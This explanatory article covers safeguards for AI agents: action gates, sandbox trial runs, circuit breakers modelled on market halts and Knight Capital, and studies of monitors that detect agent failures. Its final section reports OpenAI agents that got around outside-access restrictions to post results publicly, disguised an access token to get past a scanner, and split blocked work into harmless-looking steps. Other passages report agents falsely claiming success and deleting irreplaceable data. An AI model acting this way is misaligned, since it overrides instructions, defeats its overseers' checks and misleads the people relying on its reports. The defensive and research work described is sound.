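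Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, use a stricter definition, under which a gate fails whenever it would allow an action that the task doesn't need, even if the agent never attempts it. In one task, the user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. Their software presents the gate with other possible actions, such as checking the balance or paying a stranger, and records what it would allow. They weight each unnecessary action by harm, from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible one that affects money or another person:

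leakage = total weight of unnecessary actions allowed / total weight of unnecessary actions offered

In a test of auto mode and four other defences on 97 tasks, leakage varied widely. Two of the defences had almost equal leakage, but the share of tasks they let the agent finish differed by 37 percentage points. A leakage score therefore doesn't show whether a gate is usable, and a gate that few attacks get past in testing may still let a different attacker do more.

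### Prompts, isolation and fixed rules

Asking for approval every time is the best option if the person reads each request, and Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to production systems. Reducing the number of prompts would help, but probably not enough, since even testers early in their sessions refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Saving human review for irreversible actions makes more sense, as with the large refunds in the refund shop.

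Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and little or no network access, so a bad command can destroy only what is inside. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Auto mode doesn't replace sandboxing, which Anthropic still recommended for Claude Code when the mode launched, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

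Fixed permission rules allow or deny commands that match a pattern. They are quick and consistent, while a model's answers may vary, but they can't express much of what developers want. For example, a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and permission patterns don't inspect content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in a plain-text instruction file and estimates that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Comparison with human judgements suggests that the estimate is too high.

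Both fixed rules and auto mode judge a command mainly by its text, which may not show what the command will do. A standard cleanup command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on each project's scripts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of gate, called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox first. A model then reads a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

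The comparison of the gates used 682 development tasks with a hidden danger and 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file. Each of the 102 also had a harmless version, identical except for the tool's code, to measure how often the gates blocked safe actions.

| Gate | Development tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-tool tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
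| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On the development tasks, auto mode and the fixed rules differed by about one task in 682. These figures don't show how auto mode normally performs, because Wu and colleagues ran it with other companies' models as both agent and classifier. The first three rows also differ in their surrounding software, so the fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, where only the gate changed.

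Without the report, the model in Caper blocked 62% of the harmless twins, compared with 1% when it had the report, so a stricter gate wouldn't have solved the problem. The trial run raised the cost of a task only from $0.017 to $0.019.

Its main limitation is that restoring the sandbox can't bring back anything that has left it. Wu and colleagues therefore turned off the network during trial runs, which works for tasks that involve only code and local files. An agent can't try sending an e-mail or paying a supplier and then undo it, so those actions still have to be approved or blocked in advance.

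## Trading halts and Knight Capital: how circuit breakers work and fail

An action gate usually checks one action at a time, so it can miss a large loss that builds up over a thousand actions that each look reasonable. A circuit breaker can catch this because it measures a running total, such as money spent. US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, so they have had far longer than anyone running AI agents to learn how breakers fail.

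Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because none of its limits could stop its own orders. Its automated trading software followed fixed rules and had no language model. The case matters for agents because the software acted much faster than people could work out what was wrong.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

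In late July, Knight installed new code on its SMARS servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused an old on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest it afterwards. During the July installation, a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody noticed. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

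From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending new orders without counting the shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss was more than $10 million for each minute the orders ran.

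Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so orders activated Power Peg there too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response, but here it left SMARS connected to the market. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

### Why Knight's limits didn't stop the orders

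The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block new orders. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a risk screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff also couldn't tell where the trades came from, because the account held positions from several sources.

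Another control limited the price of each order, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. A price limit also can't catch too many orders if each one's price is within the limit.

If SMARS had blocked new orders once the unwanted position reached $100 million, it would have done so after about 41 seconds, assuming the position grew at an even pace. Knight's loss was about 7% of its final position, so at the same ratio it would have lost about $7 million. A simpler check, which the SEC found Knight lacked, would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. This check needs no dollar threshold, because the router should never trade more shares than customers ordered.

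Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking which other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Halting a whole market

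The exchanges created their breakers after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on one day in October 1987. The current version compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its previous close every second. A fall of 7% halts trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

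The exchanges set these thresholds by trial and error. Early thresholds were in index points. The 350-point threshold equaled a fall of about 5.4% when the exchanges chose it in January 1997, but the index had risen by October, when a fall of only 4.5% tripped the breaker for the first time. Prices kept falling when the market reopened, and a second halt closed it for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in May 2010, when prices fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without a halt. An agent's limits can go out of date in the same way if they are fixed in dollars or calls while its workload grows.

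All four halts in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, were at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Time of halt | Index at the close, compared with the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but nobody knows how they would have moved without a halt. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, with advisers from trading firms, so it was partly judging its own work. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the exchanges' global industry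 group, is also favourable.

The halts took effect at different times on different exchanges. The main futures exchange stopped trading manually about a minute after each halt, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived too late.

China's circuit breaker lasted less than a week. From the start of January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move halted it for the rest of the day. The breaker tripped on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended half an hour into the morning session. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker and said it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

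### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Traders who expect a halt may sell early because they don't want to be stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market in which prices swing more sharply and trading increases as prices approach the threshold, making a halt more likely. The researchers report that market data support these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few stocks that reached their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards a ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. This is only indirect evidence about selling, because a ceiling limits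 price rises.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 and 12.18% on 16 March, without reaching the next threshold on either day. But a few near misses can't rule out a magnet effect, because it would only make a halt more likely, not certain. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the index has never approached under the current rules.

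The effect probably depends on how close and how severe the next halt is. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders returning from the 15-minute pause had good reason to sell before the market closed for the day. Many in the US industry suspected the same problem after the 1997 halts, when the thresholds were also close together. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the two January halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

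### Closed, open and half-open

Software engineers use a smaller kind of breaker to protect a program when another program it calls is failing. The breaker has three states, named after electrical circuits. When it is closed, calls go through as normal. When it is open, it rejects every call immediately. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets one call through as a test.

Suppose the invoice agent looks up suppliers' bank details through a tool that has stopped responding. Each call fails after 10 seconds. The breaker opens after five failures in a row and waits 60 seconds before allowing a test call.

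| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Closed | The agent makes the first of five calls, all of which fail |
| 10:00:50 | Open | The breaker rejects further calls at once, and the agent works on other invoices |
| 10:01:50 | Half-open | One test call goes through and fails ten seconds later |
| 10:02:00 | Open | The 60-second wait starts again |
| 10:03:00 | Half-open | A second test call succeeds |
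| 10:03:01 | Closed | Normal calls resume and the failure count returns to zero |

Without the breaker, the agent could have made 18 failing calls in those three minutes instead of six. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that applies the three states to each of an agent's tools and sends work to an alternative while a tool's breaker is open. After a successful test, the system increases traffic gradually so that the recovering tool doesn't fail again under load.

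The benefit is larger when many agents share a service. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a simulation in which 100 agents turn at the same time to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each agent retried every second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute and keep the provider overloaded. *FailureAtlas* recommends a shared breaker and retries that wait longer after each failure, with a random delay added so that the agents don't all return together.

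An open breaker may also lead an agent to try a different tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) recorded what agents did after a tool failed. In one setup, MCPBench, they called a different tool 68% of the time and the same tool 21%. Agents built with the LangChain framework switched tools 33% of the time and retried the same one 24%. In the remaining cases, the agent finished without another call.

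Switching tools is helpful when the agent needs an exchange rate but risky when it is making a payment. If the bank's payment tool is unavailable, the agent might try a company card, much as the PocketOS agent looked for another credential. A breaker on payments therefore has to cover every tool that can move money.

### Breakers for an agent

The limits in this table are illustrative and apply to the invoice agent.

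| What the breaker watches | Signal | Sample limit | What stops | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Value of the day's transfers | Three times the usual total | All payments | Finance manager |
| Running costs | Model and tool charges for one invoice | $1 | Work on that invoice | Engineer |
| Repeated calls | Identical calls in a row | 3 | Work on that invoice | Engineer |
| Error bursts | Failures of one tool in a row | 5 | Calls to that tool | Software, after a successful test call |
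| Scope | Attempts to change records unrelated to the invoice | 1 | All changes and payments | Finance manager |
| Rate of change | Records changed or deleted | 20 in a minute | All changes to records | Database administrator |

Only the error breaker restarts by itself, because a failing tool usually has nothing to do with the agent's judgement. After any other breaker trips, a person should find out why before restarting anything. The agent shouldn't be able to reset a breaker or raise its limit.

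The payment total should include transfers that the agent has scheduled but the bank hasn't sent. Knight's position limits didn't count outstanding orders, so they would have understated its exposure even if they had been connected to order entry. The limit also has to allow for ordinary peaks. If legitimate payments exceed it at the end of every quarter, staff will soon restart the agent without checking why it stopped.

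A limit on running costs matters because each step of a loop costs more than the last. The software normally sends the whole history back to the model on every call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

With P at 2,000 and T at 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 tokens and a hundred calls use 5.15 million, about 79 times as many.

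Counting identical calls misses an agent that changes a word each time, so a cap on total steps is also useful. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that LangChain and OpenAI's agent toolkit both provide one, and that LangChain warns of infinite loops if a developer turns it off. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, adds limits on elapsed time and on the risk of a forbidden change. When an agent reaches a limit, it must stop, hand over to a person or undo its work.

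### Tests on language-model agents

Zhang and colleagues tested spending and loop limits on working agents. They first measured short, harmless tasks, none of which cost more than $0.025. They then gave an agent running on Mistral Small 4 a set of 24 longer tasks, with a breaker set at $0.10, four times that amount. The breaker cut off nine of the tasks, and the agent completed only 13.

Zhang and colleagues then let the breaker raise its limit to $0.13 or $0.16 when separate software confirmed that the agent had reached a milestone. The agent's own claims of progress didn't count. The agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks, and the breaker cut off none. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. They didn't try a fixed limit of $0.16, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the larger budget.

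A loop limit that allowed five tool-using turns in a row did worse. It stopped all 60 legitimate tasks in another set, which needed 8 to 12 steps each. A limit based on sudden growth in the text sent to the model was much more selective, tripping in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. In replays of sessions where a malicious tool drove up costs, it also tripped earlier, usually at the second or third turn, while the remaining limits mostly took four to six turns.

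The combined limits stopped all 41 recorded runaway sessions, whether the settings were strict, moderate or relaxed. Zhang and colleagues designed both the attacks and the breakers, so a different attacker might do better. Spending exceeded the limits only slightly, because the breakers checked the total before every model call.

Warning the agent before it reaches a limit can also help. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested this on 217 questions about videos, chosen because they often sent an agent into loops. The agent had 125 steps, or about 42 tool calls. Without warnings, it gave no answer to 32 questions. When it received warnings after using 65% of its steps, it answered all of them, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%.

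An agent that sees its limit coming may rush to finish, much as traders may rush to sell when they see a halt coming. Rushing is useful when the agent is answering a question about a video, but it could be harmful if the agent skips a check to complete a payment. These tests don't cover that case, and there seem to be no comparable results for circuit breakers that limit an agent's scope or its changes to business records.

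### Wrong actions that trip nothing

Suppose the invoice agent receives a forged invoice for $8,000 and pays it. Every signal in the table of breakers stays normal, because the amount is ordinary, the agent makes one call, the bank accepts it, and paying invoices is the agent's job. A limit on the number of requests would not have stopped the PocketOS agent either, because it needed only one valid request to delete the production database.

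Software that counts errors also misses tasks that an agent wrongly reports as done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' reports with the actual state of the apps in AppWorld. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were false reports of success. Wrong but plausible tool outputs don't raise ordinary errors, so *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests them separately from timeouts and malformed data.

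Catching these failures requires an independent source of facts. The company can compare the account number on an invoice with one that a person has verified, and compare the bank's records with its own purchase orders at the end of the day. The account check can prevent the payment. The end-of-day comparison only reveals it afterwards, but it also catches payments that the agent reported but that never happened.

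### Stopping halfway through a transaction

A circuit breaker can itself cause errors by stopping an agent partway through a task. Suppose it trips after the invoice agent has sent a transfer but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid. When someone restarts the agent, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. If the agent marks invoices as paid first, a halt between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid, and the records don't show it.

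Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the effects of similar interruptions, using crashes and lost replies rather than breaker trips. The test system added alerts, updated support tickets and changed case statuses based on recorded model outputs. Simple setups carried out the same action more than once in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request.

The full setup did so in none. It gave each action a permanent identifier, and the receiving system ignored any request whose identifier it had already processed. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Idempotence prevents double payment, but it doesn't tell the agent whether the original request went through. When Xu kept the identifiers but removed the step that checks the outcome with the receiving system, the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials where the crash came after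 the action. With that step in place, the system determined the outcome in every one.

In another test with lost or delayed replies, the simple setups repeated every alert and ticket update but none of the case changes, because the receiving system accepted a case change only if the case was still in its earlier state. A payment system could apply the same rule by accepting a transfer only while the invoice is unpaid and changing the invoice's status in the same operation.

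These protections slowed the system to about one-seventh of its original speed. That would hardly matter for an agent paying a few hundred invoices a day, but it would for one handling thousands of requests a minute. When Xu made the full setup fail to save its own records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and its thousands of trials reuse 24 constructed cases on a single test system, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real payment system.

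The company therefore has to decide in advance where the agent may stop. When the breaker trips, it can usually block new invoices and let the agent finish the current one. If the limit concerns the payments themselves, the breaker should block them immediately, and a person should then check the bank's records for each unfinished invoice before restarting the agent. Knight faced a larger version of this problem. After it stopped the orders, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions and had to decide how to get rid of them.

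## An audit agent under monitoring: which failures are found

A circuit breaker needs a preset limit, but for many signals, such as how completely an agent reads a set of documents, nobody knows beforehand what that limit should be. A statistical monitor can instead compare each document or run with others and raise an alert when one is unusual. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this on an agent that audits company accounts. Their monitors raised 10,453 alerts, but the alerts looked the same whether or not the researchers had inserted an error into the documents.

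### The agent and the inserted errors

The agent carries out one audit procedure, a search for bills that a company should have recorded in the period under audit but didn't. The test data describe 120 fictional manufacturers, each with a bundle of ten files, including invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements. For 100 of the companies, the agent processed the bundle twice, once clean and once with a single inserted error. For the other 20, it processed only a clean bundle, for a total of 220 runs.

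The inserted errors were wrong totals, wrong unit prices, quantities that differed between documents, mismatched supplier details and dates out of sequence. Each kind came in four levels of difficulty, from large discrepancies to barely noticeable ones.

The agent had two known defects. It identified each document's type on arrival but didn't pass the type to the data extractor, which therefore treated everything as an invoice, even bank statements. The part that compares documents with one another never received any, and it passed every file. The agent reported no findings in any run, so it caught none of the 100 inserted errors. Boston and colleagues deliberately chose an agent in this state because they believe most agents enter service before their parts are fully connected.

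### Three scopes of monitoring

Monitoring within a run checks each document against a rule or compares it with the others in that run. Monitoring across runs compares a whole run with other runs. Structural monitoring checks whether the parts of the system fit together, for example whether every document that arrived also reached the later stages.

The study used eight monitors, all based on fixed rules or statistics. They analysed the agent's logs after each run ended, so they could not have stopped the agent during a run.

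| Scope | Alerts | Runs with an alert | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | 10,136 | All | The extractor treated every document as an invoice (10,057 alerts) |
| Across runs | 97 | 41% | Unusual processing times (74) or unusually incomplete extraction (23) |
| Structural | 220 | All | Hidden files in the folders |

The structural monitor raised the same alert in every run because the agent had processed only 10 of 20 expected documents. The other ten were hidden files that Apple's operating system creates, and the test software had counted them as documents. Boston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this was a fault in the test, but their conclusions still describe it as a gap in the agent. None of the monitors directly identified the real gap, which was that the comparison stage received no documents.

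### How the statistical alert works

The statistical monitors use z-scores. A z-score states how far a value lies from the average of a comparison group, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). For a whole run, the calculation is

z = (score of the run − average of the other runs) / standard deviation of the other runs

The monitor for incomplete extraction raises an alert when z falls below −2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary runs will trigger an alert by chance, or about 5 in 220. Some of this monitor's 23 alerts may therefore be due to ordinary variation.

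The run is left out of its own comparison group because a very bad run would otherwise change the average and standard deviation used to judge it. Suppose nine runs extract 89, 90, 90, 91, 91, 91, 92, 92 and 93% of the expected data, and a tenth extracts 81%. The first nine average 91 with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the tenth run has a z-score of −8.2. Including the tenth run in the group lowers the average to 90 and raises the standard deviation to 3.37, so its z-score is only −2.7.

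| Tenth run extracts | z-score, run left out | z-score, run included |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | −8.2 | −2.7 |
| 61% | −24.5 | −2.8 |

When the group includes the run itself, a much worse result hardly changes the score. The largest possible z-score in a group of n is (n − 1)/√n, according to the teaching website Statistics By Jim, so the limit for a group of ten is 2.85. This limit seems to have disabled one of the study's monitors, which raised an alert only when processing time had a z-score above 3. Comparisons within a run include the document being judged, so with ten documents this monitor could never raise an alert, and the published counts contain none from it.

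Leaving one run out doesn't help when several runs are bad in the same way. If three runs out of twelve extract 81%, each one's comparison group contains the other two, and its z-score is −1.95, just short of an alert. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this problem, known as masking, in its documentation for a related test. If every run has the same defect, comparing them can't reveal it, because none of them is unusual. One monitor found the extractor's defect because it applied a fixed rule, checking extracted data against the source document.

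### Severity levels and routing

Boston and colleagues then sorted the alerts by severity, using four levels adapted from a US military safety standard.

| Level | Meaning | Response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Halt processing and escalate at once | 0 |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong, or important findings are missed | A person reviews before anyone relies on the result | 243 |
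| L3, marginal | Results are degraded but usable | Automatic tracking, with periodic sampling | 10,210 |
| L4, negligible | Little effect | Automatic handling or none | 0 |

People therefore had 243 alerts to investigate instead of 10,453, a 43-fold reduction. At five minutes per alert, that is about 20 hours of work instead of 870.

The severity of an alert depended only on which monitor raised it. All alerts about incomplete extraction or missing documents counted as L2, and all others as L3. The full method, which builds on FMEA, also considers how likely a failure is and how far its effects spread, but this test didn't use those factors. Sorting by monitor is quick and consistent, but a single wrong rating misdirects every alert from that monitor.

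At least one rating looks wrong. An extractor that treats bank statements as invoices can easily cause an audit agent to miss important findings, which is the definition of L2. The 10,057 alerts about this error were rated L3 and tracked automatically, so nobody had to look at them. Of the 243 alerts that went to people, 220 concerned the hidden files, and the other 23, about incomplete extraction, described side effects of the error at best.

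Automatic tracking doesn't delete anything, and an engineer who looked at the totals would soon notice 46 identical alerts in every run. But grouping alerts by cause would bring them to someone's attention more reliably. The 10,057 alerts would become one item on a list short enough for a person to read in full, so they would see it whatever its severity rating.

### Why the inserted errors stayed hidden

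Across the 100 companies that had both runs with errors and clean runs, Boston and colleagues found no difference in how the alerts varied between the two, although they had expected one. They think the structural defects hid the errors. When the extractor misreads every document in the same way, a 2.5% discrepancy in one total does not visibly change the alerts. They expect this only from defects that affect all documents alike. A defect that affected only long documents, for example, would leave errors in short ones detectable.

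This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by repairing the defects and running the agent again. A simpler possibility is that the monitors would have missed the errors even in a working system, because most of them measured how complete, confident or fast the extraction was, and an agent can do well on all three while reading an invoice with a wrong total. The study also doesn't report separate alert counts for the clean and error runs, so readers can't judge how small a difference it could have detected.

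The 43-fold reduction therefore shows only that the rules sent fewer alerts to people. Boston and colleagues point out that the reduction would have been 445-fold without the hidden-file alerts. A rule that discarded every alert would score even better on this measure. To show that the sorting saved work safely, Boston and colleagues would have needed to report how many real failures still reached a person. Nothing suggests that any of the 100 inserted errors did.

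Their advice to start monitoring early is still sensible, because the monitors did expose a real defect in the extractor. But the evidence comes from one agent with two particular defects, working on synthetic documents for one audit procedure. There are no results from production. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, which works on the reliability of AI agents, so they have an interest in the method looking useful. The authors present the later stages of their approach, in which monitors would detect errors once the defects are repaired, as a hypothesis.

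The inserted errors may be the most useful part of the study for other companies. An audit firm can put 100 known errors into test documents and count how many its agent reports. The agent in the study reported none of the inserted errors, which is enough reason to keep it out of service, even before anyone reads the alerts.

### Higher detection rates, and what counts as a failure

Other researchers report much better results, partly because they define failure in ways that are easier to detect. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers two systems, one for stock market questions and one for research and writing. The researchers labelled a run as anomalous if it departed from the path an expert expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or produced an error. Their best model, trained on labelled runs, caught 97% of the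 anomalies in the first system and 99% in the second. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 1 of 271 normal runs in the first and 6 of 49 in the second.

The model's inputs included the total number of steps and the number of different steps, which together nearly reveal whether a run repeated a step. High scores are therefore less impressive than they look. The anomalies the model missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or producing an error. Pathak and colleagues list answers that omit crucial information among the silent failures that matter, but their labels don't cover these omissions. A run that took the expected path but left out half the answer would count as normal.

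Naagarajan and Streif used a harder definition of failure, under which a run fails if it leaves the customer database in the wrong state. Their detector learns only from successful runs and measures how far the agent's internal activity, text and tool errors differ from those in the successful runs. With a threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failures. They had only 21 successful runs for setting that threshold, so the 10% corresponds to about two runs. Because of the base-rate problem, only 25% of the detector's alerts would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

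Both studies analysed finished runs, so neither detector could have stopped a harmful action.

### Detecting failures during the run

A live monitor has to decide after every step whether to let the agent continue. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define such a monitor as having access only to the steps so far, not to later steps or the outcome. The monitor also has to be fast. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that a language model acting as a judge takes 0.56 to 0.73 seconds per check, while the small detector it presents takes 0.03 seconds.

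Dubey (2026) tested a live monitor in the single-author preprint *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step and compares the agent's text, its uncertainty about each word, and its tool use with those of healthy runs. It caught 54% of failures but also flagged 17% of healthy runs.

A simple program that recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools had returned did better on the same runs. It caught 60% of failures, or 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required tool call. It raised no false alarms in 127 healthy runs (63 in the first test and 64 when Dubey repeated it), so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2.4%.

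| Detector | When it works | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market system | After the run | 97% | 0.4% |
| Pathak and colleagues, research system | After the run | 99% | 12% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | After the run | 63% | 10% |
| Dubey, statistical monitor | During the run | 54% | 17% |
| Dubey, recalculated totals | When the agent gives its answer | 60% | 0% |
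| Dubey, totals and required calls | When the agent gives its answer | 96% | 0% |

The rows come from different tasks with different definitions of failure, so only Dubey's three can be compared directly. Recalculation also needs a task with a checkable total and a known list of required calls, and it can't detect a plausible but false number from a tool. But audits contain many checkable totals, and a program that recalculated them from the original files could probably have caught some of the errors the audit agent missed, because it wouldn't have depended on the broken extractor.

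Statistical monitors also need recalibration whenever the agent changes. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. On the roughly 2,300 runs from *AgentForesight*, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 5% of failures, about as many as random flagging would. In that collection, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error, which left little time to detect it.

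*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found early warning difficult. On simulated airline and retail tasks, the tested methods rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one at most 65% of the time on average, where 50% is chance. The best method reached 82% on coding tasks, but failed runs there tended to be shorter. A model given only the size of the run so far did about as well as one also given the dependencies between steps.

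Catching a failure early is useful only if something then corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the fault was detected in about a third, and the response never removed it. Dubey's system returned a flagged run to the last point at which the agent had gathered facts and continued from there. This rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent tried again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%.

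### Finding the step that went wrong

Once a monitor has flagged a run, an engineer needs to know which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people marked the decisive mistake. The best methods at the time found the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. On 126 runs from Who&When, Zhao and colleagues report 45% for GPT-5.5 and between 45% and 50% for the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. All of these runs had failed, so the test can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm on a successful run.

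Failures are harder to find in longer runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs of agents doing software, computer and scientific work, and had people mark the first mistake in each. The best of six large models found that mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer runs, though the six did not include the two newest models. A small model trained on these labels did better. When it chose the best of several attempts at the same task, the success rate on one computer benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

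Scores of this kind depend heavily on how people labelled the runs. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step. It was right between 67% and 96% of the time on sets where most agents had given up early, because the labels there mark where the agent stopped. For failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule did barely better than chance. A company buying a fault-finding tool should ask how much more accurate it is than this rule.

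Rahman and colleagues also found serious harm in runs that had passed their final test. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run counted as a success, so a monitor that learns from successful runs could treat that deletion as normal.

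## OpenAI in 2026: monitors that pause running agents

A monitor that detects a problem during a run helps little unless someone can stop the run in time. In 2026, OpenAI had trouble with both detecting problems and stopping runs. In June, its staff received an alert about some of its agents but let the run continue. In July, no alert came for eleven days, and in September, an alert came but the automatic stop failed.

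### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

In one internal exercise, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub, where anyone can read them, and the model followed those instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later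 record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an access token. The model disguised the token and tried again, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. An action gate that checks one command at a time can easily miss this, because the second command looks harmless on its own.

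IT Brief UK reports that after an "access denied" error, one of OpenAI's internal coding agents split a suspicious piece of work into steps small enough that none looked wrong, and only later switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that the wording of its prompt had encouraged this. OpenAI reworded it, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

### The pause and the replay

OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model. It turned the incidents into tests and trained the model to retain instructions better, because its models had retained them less well as runs grew longer. It also made it easier for users to see what the model had done in a session, and added a monitor.

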